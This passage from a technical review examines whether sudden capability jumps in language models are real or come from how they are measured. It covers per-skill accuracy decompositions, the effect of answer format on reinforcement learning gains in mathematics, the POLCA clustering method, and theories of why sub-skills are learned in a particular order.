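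Their main example was arithmetic with models of the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on multiplication and addition rose sharply with model size, while the number of token edits needed to correct an answer fell much more smoothly. Larger test sets also helped, because they could distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), objects that this measure is a poor guide to arithmetic ability. An answer of 2724 instead of 9724 is only one token off, but it is wrong by 7,000. The survey also points out that a logarithmic axis can make a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. Taking the *k*-th root of accuracy gives the corresponding rise for each digit. With five independent digits, 10% accuracy requires 63% on each digit, so accuracy per digit rose from about 63% to nearly 100% while the models grew roughly tenfold.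 This gain is large, though the scoring rule makes it look larger than it is.

If the product account is right, such exaggeration should be common. Okawa and colleagues tested the account during training. They trained image generators on simple pictures that varied in shape, colour and size, leaving out some combinations, and then requested the missing ones. Classifiers estimated the separate probabilities that each picture had the right shape, colour and size, and the score was the product of the three. For small blue triangles, this score rose suddenly late in training, whereas the sum of the three probabilities rose smoothly.

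The separate curves show that colour was the bottleneck. The models produced roughly the right shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch, but red dominated the training pictures, and the models managed small blue triangles only around the 40th epoch. The late rise in the product therefore came more from this one skill than from many equal gains combining. Because the score was defined as a product, the experiment couldn't test whether the three skills were independent.

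Alpay and Alakkad compared all-or-nothing and partial-credit scores for nine weak to mid-level language models on 23 logic and algebra problems. They describe the all-or-nothing score as jumping and the partial-credit score as rising smoothly. But the best model scored 22 on both, while the runner-up scored 11 with all-or-nothing scoring and 13 with partial credit. Because the gap is wide either way, the results offer little support for the idea that the scoring rule alone made the best model stand out. The nine models are also unrelated, so their scores don't show how accuracy changes during training.

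In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found turning points that remained when they used a smoother measure. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints throughout training on twelve sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The turning point came at about the same loss for all three model sizes.

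For the two sets of exam questions, they also plotted the probability of the right option, which is continuous, and it turned at the same loss. The Brier score, another continuous measure, was already falling before the turning point. It is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, added over the options. Its fall doesn't necessarily show hidden progress, because the score can fall without any gain in knowledge. With four options, a model's expected score is 1.5 if it confidently picks one at random and 0.75 if it gives each option 25%.

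Each answer on these exams is a single letter, so multiplying over the parts of the answer can't explain why accuracy stayed flat. After the turning point, however, performance rose gradually as the loss fell, rather than leaping suddenly. The model might also have to combine several skills to choose the right letter, and a continuous score for that letter wouldn't reveal them.

### Two peaks across training runs

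Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, which a single curve can't show. Runs in one cluster mostly failed, runs in the other mostly succeeded, and few fell in between.

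A researcher who trains one model of each size might therefore see a jump or a smooth curve, depending on which clusters the models happen to fall into. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy, and the average accuracy of those runs, mostly changed gradually. (The exception was the step from two layers to three, where success first became possible.)

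To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error score. For each question, they took the highest loss on any token of the right answer, then averaged these losses over the questions. They used the highest loss because a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If a question's highest loss is below 0.69, the model gives every right token a probability above one half and so gets the whole answer right. The distribution of this error score across seeds also had two peaks.

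Two peaks at the end of training show that an average over runs can fall where there are almost no runs. They don't prove that each successful run improved suddenly, since a run might have reached the higher cluster slowly. The average can also misrepresent individual runs at a given point in training if they jump at different times, as Ma's did between epochs 65 and 337. The average curve then rises slowly while each run rises fast, so it helps to plot the individual runs.

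The evidence outside these experiments is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues in which language models abruptly began to memorise facts as model size or the share of fact-rich training text increased, and the loss also changed sharply. They also describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of several thousand public models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Comparing many different models could blur transitions that occur at different points.

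Schaeffer and colleagues' argument shows that a steep accuracy curve on many-part answers isn't evidence of a sudden change in the model, but it doesn't rule out sudden changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues found flat stretches that persist under a continuous measure, and Zhao and colleagues found real divisions between otherwise identical runs. Neither result identifies what changed inside the model. One can test a given jump by plotting accuracy on each part, or a continuous measure of the parts, next to the joint accuracy and checking whether they start to improve faster at the same time.

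### Answer format as the first part

Even a one-letter answer has two requirements, because the grading program must be able to read it. This gives a chain with two factors:

accuracy = P(usable form) × P(right | usable form)

Zhao and colleagues' experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, shows how much the first factor can matter. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer of a half-billion-parameter language model with random weights, then continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

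When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to 0% because they did not produce valid choices. At 10% of the mixture, the runs split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20% of the mixture, all 80 runs scored around 25% or more. Since the questions have four options, 25% is the chance level of the second factor. A run that moves from 0% to 25% has learned to name one of the options, but its accuracy is not evidence that it knows any of the answers. The runs also split into two clusters by loss, and a statistical test at the 10% mixture rejected the hypothesis of a single peak.

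The height of a plateau can thus indicate which factor is limiting accuracy. The models that Du, Zeng and colleagues trained plateaued at 25% on MMLU, so they were already giving answers in a usable format but could not yet tell the options apart. A plateau near 0% would have suggested that the format was the limiting factor.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) studied how language models handle this format internally. They copied internal activity from one prompt to another to see which parts of the network affected the choice, and translated intermediate activity into words. A small number of specialised components first selected an answer symbol and then strengthened it. With unfamiliar prompts, a further step matched the choice to the symbols in use. These steps occur while the model processes one question, not over the course of training, but they suggest that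 using the format is a separate ability from knowing the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend testing it separately.

### How much of a gain in mathematics is format?

Most of the recent measurements come from reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model writes solutions, a program rewards the good ones, usually those with the right final answer, and training makes similar solutions more probable. The program checks for the final answer in a specified place, such as a box or a pair of tags. A right answer elsewhere may get no reward, so the model can improve its score just by learning where to put the answer.

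Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, counted usable answers and right answers separately for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The last column below divides the third by the second:

| Moment | Usable form | Right and usable | Right, given usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.2% | 5.0% | 54% |
| After short training | 53.3% | 17.5% | 33% |
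| After 2,000 further steps | 98.3% | 40.8% | 42% |

The short training multiplied accuracy by 3.5 and the share of usable answers by 5.8. On the logarithmic scale, format accounts for 140% of the rise, because the second factor, accuracy among usable answers, fell. The model may not have become worse at mathematics, since the few answers it put in the right form at first may have been to easier problems. The fall could also be noise. The reported percentages fit a test of 120 problems, which would make the first value in the last column 6 out of 11, with a 95% interval from 28% to 79%. The interval for the second value would run from 23% to 45%.

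The further training improved both factors. If it began where the short training ended, format accounts for 72% of the additional rise on the logarithmic scale and correctness for 28%. But an answer can be right without being usable, so putting correctness first is just as valid. Du, Tang and colleagues also graded answers regardless of format, and the share of right answers rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. With that share as the first factor, correctness accounts for 36% of the additional rise. In either order, roughly a third or less of the rise came from getting more problems right.

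There were further signs that much of the early gain came from presentation. The internal features that training strengthened most were mainly ones for line breaks, mathematical symbols and the start of new steps. Artificially strengthening these features in the original model, without any reinforcement learning, raised the share of usable answers from 9.2% to 60.0% and accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%. The share of answers that were right regardless of format changed only modestly.

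Even a gain in correctness may come from using existing abilities more reliably. Du, Tang and colleagues selected 29 word problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts.

Another way to estimate the role of format is to reward nothing else. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained several models with a reward for a valid mathematical format, whether or not the answer was right, and compared them with models trained with a reward for right answers. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the two accuracy curves were almost the same for about 15 steps, which covered roughly 85% of the total improvement. The format-only curve then levelled off. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, and its last column divides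 the gain from the format reward by the gain from the correctness reward:

| Model | Before | Format reward | Correctness reward | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math 1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen-Math 7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen-Math 72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (further trained) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
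| Mistral 7B (mathematics version) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

These ratios are not shares of the format factor, because a model rewarded for format may also start to write shorter or better organised solutions and so get more problems right. Some of the differences are also small. One of the three tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 1.1 points, a quarter of the Mistral model's gain from the format reward.

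Memorisation may also help explain the high ratios for the Qwen models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports signs that Qwen2.5 has memorised the answers to MATH-500, one of the three tests. The model gave the numbers in the answers a high probability both before and after training with random rewards. If a model has already memorised the answer, most of what is left to learn is how to present it. Xin and colleagues also tested their method on newer problems, which the model is unlikely to have been trained on, and still found considerable gains, though from a reward that combined format and length.

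In other experiments too, format explains some of the improvement but not all of it. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for confidence in its answers, without using an answer key. This method generally did better than a format-only reward, although on some tests the two tied or the format reward did slightly better. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a format reward alone improved results on MATH-500 by about 29%, and by about 11% on average over several tests. According to the same paper, changing the wording around each problem can greatly affect the Qwen models' scores. The share of improvement attributed to format therefore also depends on the prompt, because learning the format can raise accuracy more when the prompt initially leads to many unusable answers.

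That last study also plotted accuracy and the number of boxed answers during training. The two rose together at first. On three tests, accuracy kept rising after the number of boxed answers had levelled off at a high value, which fits an early gain in format followed by a slower gain in correctness. Du, Tang and colleagues report the same order, and they found that about 86% of the change in the strengthened features happened within the first 50 steps.

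Neither result gives full curves for both P(usable form) and P(right | usable form), like those Saha and colleagues drew for Alchemy. The studies described here mostly compare a few points in training, or different rewards. Plotting the missing curves would require only two counts at each checkpoint, the number of usable answers and the number of those that are right.

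## Grouping questions by the skill they need

A researcher can also group questions by the skill they need and measure accuracy on each group, instead of checking each answer for conditions such as a usable format, the right country or a correct last digit. The groups' contributions add up to the total accuracy, so it is easy to divide a jump among them. It is harder to decide which questions need which skill.

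### Accuracy as a weighted sum

If every validation question belongs to exactly one group, then

accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

where each *a* is the accuracy on one group and each *w* is that group's share of the questions. If the questions stay the same at every checkpoint, so do the weights, and a group's contribution to a jump is its weight times the change in its accuracy.

In the invented run on two-digit sums, accuracy rose from 11% at step 5,000 to 97% at step 7,000. Sorting the sums by whether the last column produces a carry might give this:

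| | Share of questions | Step 5,000 | Step 6,000 | Step 7,000 | Contribution to the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 55% | 15% | 90% | 99% | 46.2 points |
| Carry | 45% | 6% | 6% | 95% | 40.1 points |
| All sums | 100% | 11% | 52% | 97% | 86.3 points |

The two groups contribute similar amounts, but at different times. Sums without a carry account for the whole rise up to step 6,000, and sums with a carry account for 89% of the rise after that.

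In a weighted sum, a group's improvement adds the same number of points whether or not the other groups have already improved, so there is no joint effect to divide among them. By contrast, when accuracy was a product of continent, country and city factors, the city factor's contribution ranged from 20 to 27 points depending on the order of the changes. The identity also holds for averages over runs, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Each group contains the same questions at every checkpoint, whereas a conditional factor covers whichever answers met the previous condition.

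The weights change if the researcher draws new questions for each checkpoint. If the share of sums without a carry happened to rise from 55% to 70%, accuracy at step 6,000 would be 65% instead of 52%, even though the model had not changed. Computing the total from the group accuracies with one fixed set of weights avoids this problem.

A weighted sum shows which questions the model got better at, but not which ability it gained. Sums with a carry require both ordinary addition and carrying, so a low score on them could come from a weakness in either skill. In the table, the model scores 90% on sums without a carry at step 6,000, which suggests that it can already add digits but can't carry.

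A sum can also hide jumps. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 small tasks, some of which came up more often than others. In each task, the network receives random bits and must learn which two matter and report whether exactly one of them is a 1. The loss on each task fell suddenly, but at different times, so the weighted average of the losses fell smoothly. Its transition was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's.

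A single task can combine several skills. In a further experiment with 32 tasks, each answer depended on two such odd-or-even results, one specific to the task and one shared with other tasks. The answer was 0 if both results were 1, and otherwise 1. On one task, the loss fell to about half a bit, stayed there and then fell again. A model that knows only the task's own result would be expected to have a loss of half a bit, because the answer must be 1 if that result is 0, but depends entirely on the shared result if it is 1. Minniti and colleagues warn that one can't tell from a jump on one task whether the model acquired one reusable computation or several partial ones.

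### Skills named in advance: in-context algebra

It is easiest to name the groups beforehand if the task has a short list of possible solution methods. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, designed such a task using small systems in which any two elements combine to give a third. One example is arithmetic on a clock with five hours, where 3 and 4 make 2. Another is the set of rotations and reflections of a square. (Mathematicians call these systems finite groups, which have nothing to do with groups of questions.)

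Each training sequence draws on one or more of these systems and gives every element a random letter. It then lists 200 facts such as "ab = c", which means that combining *a* with *b* gives *c*. The model has to predict the answer to each fact from the ones before it. The letters change with each sequence, so the model can't memorise what they stand for and must work it out from the facts.

After 200 facts, the model could answer about 90% of the questions by copying an earlier fact, so Todd and colleagues also tested it on questions where neither the same fact nor its reverse appeared in the sequence. Accuracy on these questions stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly and ended near 100%. They considered five rules the model might have learned for answering "xy = ?".

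- Verbatim copying: find "xy" earlier in the sequence and repeat its answer.
- Commutative copying: find "yx" and repeat its answer. This always works for clock arithmetic, but can fail for rotations and reflections, where the order matters.
- Identity recognition: find an element that leaves the others unchanged, as 0 does in addition. If an earlier fact says "zy = z", then *y* is that element, and *xy* must be *x*.
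- Cancellation: rule out answers until one is left. Combining an element with two different partners never gives the same result. If a system consists of *a*, *b* and *c*, and the sequence contains "ba = b" and "bb = c", then *bc* can only be *a*.
- Associativity: chain facts together, using the law that (*xg*)*h* = *x*(*gh*). If *gh* = *y*, *xg* = *f* and *fh* = *z*, then *xy* = *x*(*gh*) = (*xg*)*h* = *fh* = *z*.

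For each rule, they built a test set of sequences that contain the facts the rule needs. They also removed easier routes to the answer. The commutative set has no exact copies of the question, and the identity, cancellation and associativity sets have neither exact nor reversed copies. The trained model's scores depended on the number of facts in the sequence:

| Test set | 5 facts | 25 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
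|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | 92% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | 94% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Cancellation | 57% | 94% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Associativity | 65% | 66% | 60% | 57% | 40% |

The model had clearly mastered the first three skills on this list. Its cancellation score was high for medium-length sequences but dropped for the longest ones, perhaps because training sequences that long usually contain a copy of the fact. It never scored above about two thirds on the associativity set.

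Todd and colleagues also used these sets to follow a model through training. They scored each checkpoint on 128 questions per set, and added measures for punctuation and for knowing which letters belong to the same system. The model first learned where the equals signs and commas go, and soon afterwards which letters belong together. At about the same time, its score on the identity set rose to around 50%, because it had begun to answer with one of the two letters in the question, which is right half the time if one of them is the identity element. Verbatim copying came next, with a sharp drop in the loss, followed by commutative copying. Identity recognition and cancellation then improved together, more gradually, and associativity came last.

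The stages occurred in the same order in runs with other random seeds and settings. But with 128 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so small differences in timing between two skills may be noise.

Targeted questions can also help explain a poor overall score. Todd and colleagues tested the model on unfamiliar systems in which each element appears once in every row and column of the table of results. Cancellation works in such systems, but associativity is not guaranteed. The model got at most 50% right on questions whose answers it couldn't copy. On the subset of these for which cancellation left exactly one answer, it reached 100% at around 50 facts. It had evidently learned a cancellation rule that carries over to new systems.

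Researchers can name skills in advance for much larger models too. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked accuracy on a set of chosen tasks during the training of language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and noted when accuracy on each task passed a fixed threshold.

### How many questions each rule could solve

The test sets don't show how common each kind of question is. To measure this, Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each rule that checks whether the rule could answer a given question. They ran the programs on 2,000 ordinary sequences and on 2,000 sequences whose last question couldn't be copied. The figures below are areas under a curve, which in effect average over sequences of different lengths:

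| | Ordinary sequences | Questions that can't be copied |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | – |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | – |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All rules together | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| Model's accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The percentages for the individual rules are weights, not accuracies. For example, identity recognition could solve 28.7% of the questions whose answers can't be copied, whether or not the model got them right.

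These weights depend on the order in which the programs ran. Todd and colleagues followed the order of the table and ran each program only on the questions that the earlier ones had left unsolved. A question that both identity recognition and cancellation could solve therefore counts towards identity recognition. Among the questions that can't be solved by copying, identity recognition ran first, so its 28.7% includes every question it could solve. Cancellation could solve between 39.1% and 67.8% of them, and associativity between 16.9% and 84.7%.

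Averaging over all orders of the rules, as with the Shapley value, would treat the rules equally. It is simpler to record every rule that works for each question and make a separate group for each combination of rules. Three rules give eight groups, including one for questions that no rule solves. Each question then belongs to exactly one group, regardless of the order of the rules.

The other limitation is that the model may not use a rule that would have worked. The totals of 84.7% and 87.3% are close, which could suggest that the five rules explain nearly everything the model does. But the associativity share counts in full towards the 84.7%, and the model scored only about 60% on the associativity test. With its scores at 50 facts, the weighted sum is

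0.287 × 99% + 0.391 × 97% + 0.169 × 60% ≈ 76.5%

To reach 87.3%, the model would also need to get about 71% of the remaining questions right, although none of the rules can solve them. This estimate is rough because the scores vary with sequence length and the test sets are artificial. Still, it suggests that the unexplained part is larger than the 2.6-point gap between the two totals.

Informed guessing could account for some of it. The program for cancellation counts a question as solvable only if exactly one letter is left. A model that has narrowed the options to two letters will still be right half the time.

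A comparison of network sizes points the same way. A four-layer and an eight-layer model both got 99.4% of the questions that can't be copied right, but on the associativity test they scored 86% and 52%. If 16.9% of the questions really depended on associativity, a difference of 34 points should have cost the eight-layer model about 6 points overall. Either it answered these questions by other means, or few questions in that evaluation needed associativity. (The four-layer model has the same design as the one that scored 60% at 50 facts, so this skill also seems to vary with the run or the test conditions.)

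Todd and colleagues intervened in the model's internal activity to test causally which rules it used. They did this for every rule except associativity.

### Finding the groups in the training record

Nobody has a complete list of the skills needed to predict ordinary text. An alternative is to group the questions on which a model improved in the same way during training, then look for what they have in common.

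In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) grouped tokens by their gradients. A token's gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on that token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the same weight changes would help with both, so the model may be using the same mechanism for them. Many of the clusters, though not all, corresponded to a recognisable behaviour. However, the method puts each token in one cluster, as if predicting it took only one skill, and Michaud and colleagues think this assumption is probably unrealistic.

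Grouping questions by skill fails even for addition. To get the tens digit of 347 + 285, the model needs to add 4 and 8 and include the carry from 7 + 5, so the loss on this digit reflects both skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation) to separate them. It extends an older method that divides changes in loss among a network's weights.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced that older method, loss change allocation, in *LCA*. A weight's share of a change in loss is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, multiplied by the distance the weight moved. If the slope is −3 and the weight rises by 0.02, its share is −0.06, so it helped lower the loss. If another weight has a slope of −2 and falls by 0.01, its share is +0.02, so it raised the loss. Together, the two changed the loss by −0.04. The slope can change during a step, so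 Lan and colleagues also measured it at points in between, which kept the accumulated error below 1% of the total.

This split is also additive, but its parts are the network's weights instead of groups of questions. In networks trained to recognise images, only 50% to 58% of the weights helped in an average training step, and most weights alternated between helping and hurting. A single weight is therefore unlikely to correspond to a skill.

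POLCA replaces single weights with directions, and it computes a separate share for every token. It has three steps.

A direction is a way of changing all the weights together in fixed proportions. POLCA selects directions in which the loss has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly as the weights move. The idea comes from *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), in which Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer found that the gradient lies mostly within a few such directions, which persist for long periods of training. Learning might therefore happen mainly along them.

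In their addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues chose one direction for every 200 training steps, 50 in all. Each had the highest curvature of any direction at right angles to those already chosen, so no movement was counted twice. They dropped any direction along which the average loss had risen by the end of training, to exclude high-curvature directions where the weights only swing back and forth.

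**Assigning the loss changes.** Between two checkpoints, the part of a token's loss change that belongs to a direction is approximately

*s* · *m* + ½ · *c* · *m*²

where *s* is the slope of the token's loss in that direction, *m* is how far the weights moved along it, and *c* is the curvature. Computing the curvature for every token would take too long, so POLCA estimates it from the curvature over the whole dataset.

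In one direction, the slope of the loss might be −0.5 for digits that need a carry and 0 for all other digits. If the weights move by 0.2 in that direction, then, ignoring curvature, the loss falls by 0.1 on the digits that need a carry and stays the same on the rest. Adding up these changes from the start of training gives each token a separate curve for each direction.

The shares may not add up to the whole change in a token's loss, because POLCA captures only the changes along the directions it used. It used at most 50, while the addition model has about 9.5 million weights and therefore about 9.5 million possible directions at right angles to one another.

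An algorithm groups tokens whose loss curves have a similar shape. It does this separately for each direction, so a token can belong to a "tens digit" cluster in one direction and a "carry" cluster in another. Before clustering in each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues removed all tokens whose loss had risen along it. They also discarded the outliers that the algorithm identified.

### Carrying in addition

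Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on sums of two three-digit numbers, where they knew which digits of the answer needed a carry. They trained a three-layer transformer and followed its loss on 5,000 digits from 1,250 sums. To measure success, they calculated the purity of each cluster, meaning the share of its digits that need a carry, and reported the highest value:

| Basis for the clusters | Highest purity | Share of all carries in that cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
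|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.51 | 77% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation | 0.79 | 77% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.90 | 66% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 0.97 | 74% | 35.5% |

With random digits, 45% of sums carry into the tens column and about half carry into the hundreds. A purity of 0.51 is therefore roughly what sorting the digits by position alone would give. Clustering by raw loss largely recovered the positions but barely separated carries from non-carries. POLCA, by contrast, produced a cluster that consisted almost entirely of carries.

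The purity is the highest value among many clusters, picked using the correct labels. POLCA forms new clusters for each of up to 50 directions, so it has many more chances of a high value than a single clustering of the raw loss. The three highest values were 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, so the top result wasn't a single lucky one. But Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the clustering algorithm's settings for the best results on this task, which probably makes all the values somewhat optimistic.

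The comparison with loss change allocation is less one-sided than it looks. Kangaslahti and colleagues applied the older method only to the 50 largest of the 9.5 million weights at the end of training. Random directions, which mix all the weights, already gave a purity of 0.90. Much of the improvement in purity may therefore come from looking at many weights together rather than from choosing directions by their curvature.

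Curvature mattered much more for finding late breakthroughs. The total loss levelled off after about 1,000 steps, and the last column of the table counts clusters whose breakthrough came later than that. The breakthrough is the moment *t* at which

[*f*(*t* + 100) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − 100)]

is largest, where *f* is a token's curve and time is in training steps. This compares the change over the next 100 steps with the change over the previous 100. The cluster counts if the average of these moments is past step 1,000. But every curve has a moment at which this difference is largest, even if it is smooth or consists mostly of noise. The 35.5% therefore describes when the curves changed most, and does not establish that each change was large or sudden. The plotted curves are better evidence, and some of them do show clear drops while the raw loss is nearly flat.

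The discarded tokens are a bigger problem. On average, Kangaslahti and colleagues removed 2,361 of the 5,000 digits for each direction because the model's loss on them had risen. If learning to carry temporarily made the model worse at sums without a carry, the digits whose loss rose most might be missing from the results. The removal could also raise the purity, because in a direction that helps with carries and hurts everything else, it would leave mainly carries before any clustering. Since the share of carries in the third column leaves out the algorithm's outliers, the best cluster contains fewer than 74% of all the carries in the data.

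### Grammar in Wikipedia text

There are no ground-truth labels for the skills involved in predicting ordinary text, so clusters can only be judged by whether they make sense. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed its loss on 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss had risen. For each of the remaining 26, they removed tokens whose loss had risen, an average of 6,656 tokens, or more than half.

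The researchers labelled the clusters in two stages. A program first determined the part of speech of each token and the three tokens before it. For each of these four positions, it then found the smallest set of parts of speech that covered 70% of the cluster. If one or two were enough, the cluster got a simple label, such as "a token after punctuation". The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using each cluster's most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest its centre.

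In 22 of the 26 directions, at least one cluster had a simple label. One such cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, one cluster held noun phrases that rename something just mentioned, like "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France". A second cluster held similar phrases in a different role, such as list items. The curves of these two clusters mirrored each other, so the same movement of the weights helped with one and hurt the other. Clustering by raw loss found only a simpler skill, completing nouns made of several tokens.

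These examples are plausible, but it is hard to say how much the 22 directions prove. Each direction needed only one cluster with a simple label, and some parts of speech are so common that they might cover 70% of many arbitrary groups of tokens. Repeating the count with random groups would provide a baseline. The refined labels are also hard to check, as Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge, because they are based partly on the examples they describe. However, the labels can only express patterns of grammar and wording, so the method may also have found skills that nobody recognised.

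Both models are tiny by 2026 standards. POLCA needs the curvature of the loss and frequent checkpoints, which take a lot of compute and storage for large models. The results with random directions suggest that directions requiring less compute might be enough to find skills, though probably not late breakthroughs.

### Naming skills before or after training

The main advantage of finding the groups afterwards is that a researcher doesn't need to think of every skill in advance. An earlier study of the same addition task sorted the digits only by position, so anyone who relied on its categories would have missed carrying. POLCA separated the carries without using labels for them. Barez and colleagues also present POLCA as a way to recover transitions that no predefined measure shows. The relationship between the mirrored noun phrases would be similarly hard to anticipate, since few researchers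 would think to test whether progress on one interferes with the other.

Naming the skills first gives the groups a definite meaning and lets other researchers reuse them. Todd and colleagues, for example, reused four of their five test sets to compare models of different sizes. POLCA's clusters come from the history of one training run, so another run might divide the tokens differently.

Researchers can make labels chosen afterwards more reliable. Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer to turn numbers into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". For every word, they estimated how much each stretch of training had helped the model predict it. They then looked for a small number of units that could reproduce these estimates. Each unit is either needed for a word or not, and one word can need several. The version they selected had 13 units.

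From these units, Minniti and colleagues built a simpler model, which made the same top choice as the transformer 85% of the time. They described each of its 39 working parts by one or two properties, such as the word it produces or the position of that word. They selected the descriptions using one set of predictions and tested them on another, to guard against labels that fit only the examples used to write them. Twenty-three of the descriptions scored above 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines purity with the share of relevant cases found. However, number names follow a short, known set of rules, and the researchers have not yet checked whether the units remain stable across runs or whether the method works on ordinary text.

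POLCA's clusters and these units are both based on the loss, and a token can belong to several clusters or to none, so neither method divides accuracy directly. But a researcher can use a cluster to write an explicit rule, such as "this digit needs a carry", and sort every validation question by that rule, including those the clustering discarded. The weighted sum then applies exactly, and the researcher can use the same rule to test the next run.

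## The order in which sub-skills are learned

Models often learn sub-skills one after another. Sometimes the order is the one a person would expect, as when Todd and colleagues' algebra model mastered copying long before it made progress on associativity. In Alchemy the order was unexpected, because the model began to pick neighbours of the starting stone before it could identify which half of the cube held the answer. Two theories explain why a model might have to learn one sub-skill before another, but neither implies that the order will be intuitive.

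### Staircases: when each step makes the next one easier

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions whose inputs are all either 1 or −1, such as

*f* = *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

The network receives many inputs, most of them irrelevant, and has to learn from examples which ones matter. On average, *f* is 1 when *x*₁ is 1 and −1 when *x*₁ is −1, so a guess based on *x*₁ alone lowers the error. A guess based on *x*₂ alone doesn't help, because *f* averages 0 whichever value *x*₂ has. But among the examples with *x*₁ = 1, *f* averages 2 when *x*₂ is 1 and 0 when *x*₂ is −1. A network that already responds to *x*₁ can therefore improve by combining it with *x*₂, and later by combining both with *x*₃.

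The product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ alone offers no such path. Its average is still 0 when any one or two of its inputs are fixed, so a network gains nothing until it has all three. Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer network with 30 inputs on a sum of ten terms, from *x*₁ up to the product of ten inputs, and separately on that last product alone, using the same settings. The network learned the sum almost perfectly, learning the terms from shortest to longest, but made no real progress on the product alone.

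They also proved that training can succeed in a manageable number of steps if every term with two or more inputs contains another term with one fewer input. The proof covers an unusual network trained one neuron at a time, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary training.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, consider staircases with missing steps. They define the leap of a function as the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are taken in the most favourable order. With *d* inputs, they conjecture that training takes about *d* steps for a leap of 1 or 2, and about *d*^(*L*−1) steps for a larger leap *L*, ignoring constants and logarithms. For *d* = 100, the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ alone would take on the order of a million steps. Adding the term *x*₁*x*₂ reduces the leap from 4 to 2, and the estimate to about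 a hundred steps.

This theory predicts a plateau before each new term, and a longer one before a larger leap. In a simulation with 100 inputs and terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, the network learned the terms one at a time, in that order. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks under restrictive assumptions, including that the leaps grow as training proceeds. The theory also implies that removing an early term should stall learning of the later ones. The arithmetic experiments below tested something similar.

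### Saddles: lingering near a partial solution

A saddle is a point where the slope of the loss is zero although the loss could still fall, like the top of a mountain pass. Training slows down near a saddle because the size of its steps depends on the slope. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain where saddles come from. In many architectures, adding a unit (a neuron or an attention head) with all-zero weights to the best possible one-unit network leaves its answers unchanged and the slope of the loss at zero. The larger network is then at a saddle, because it could do better by using the second unit.

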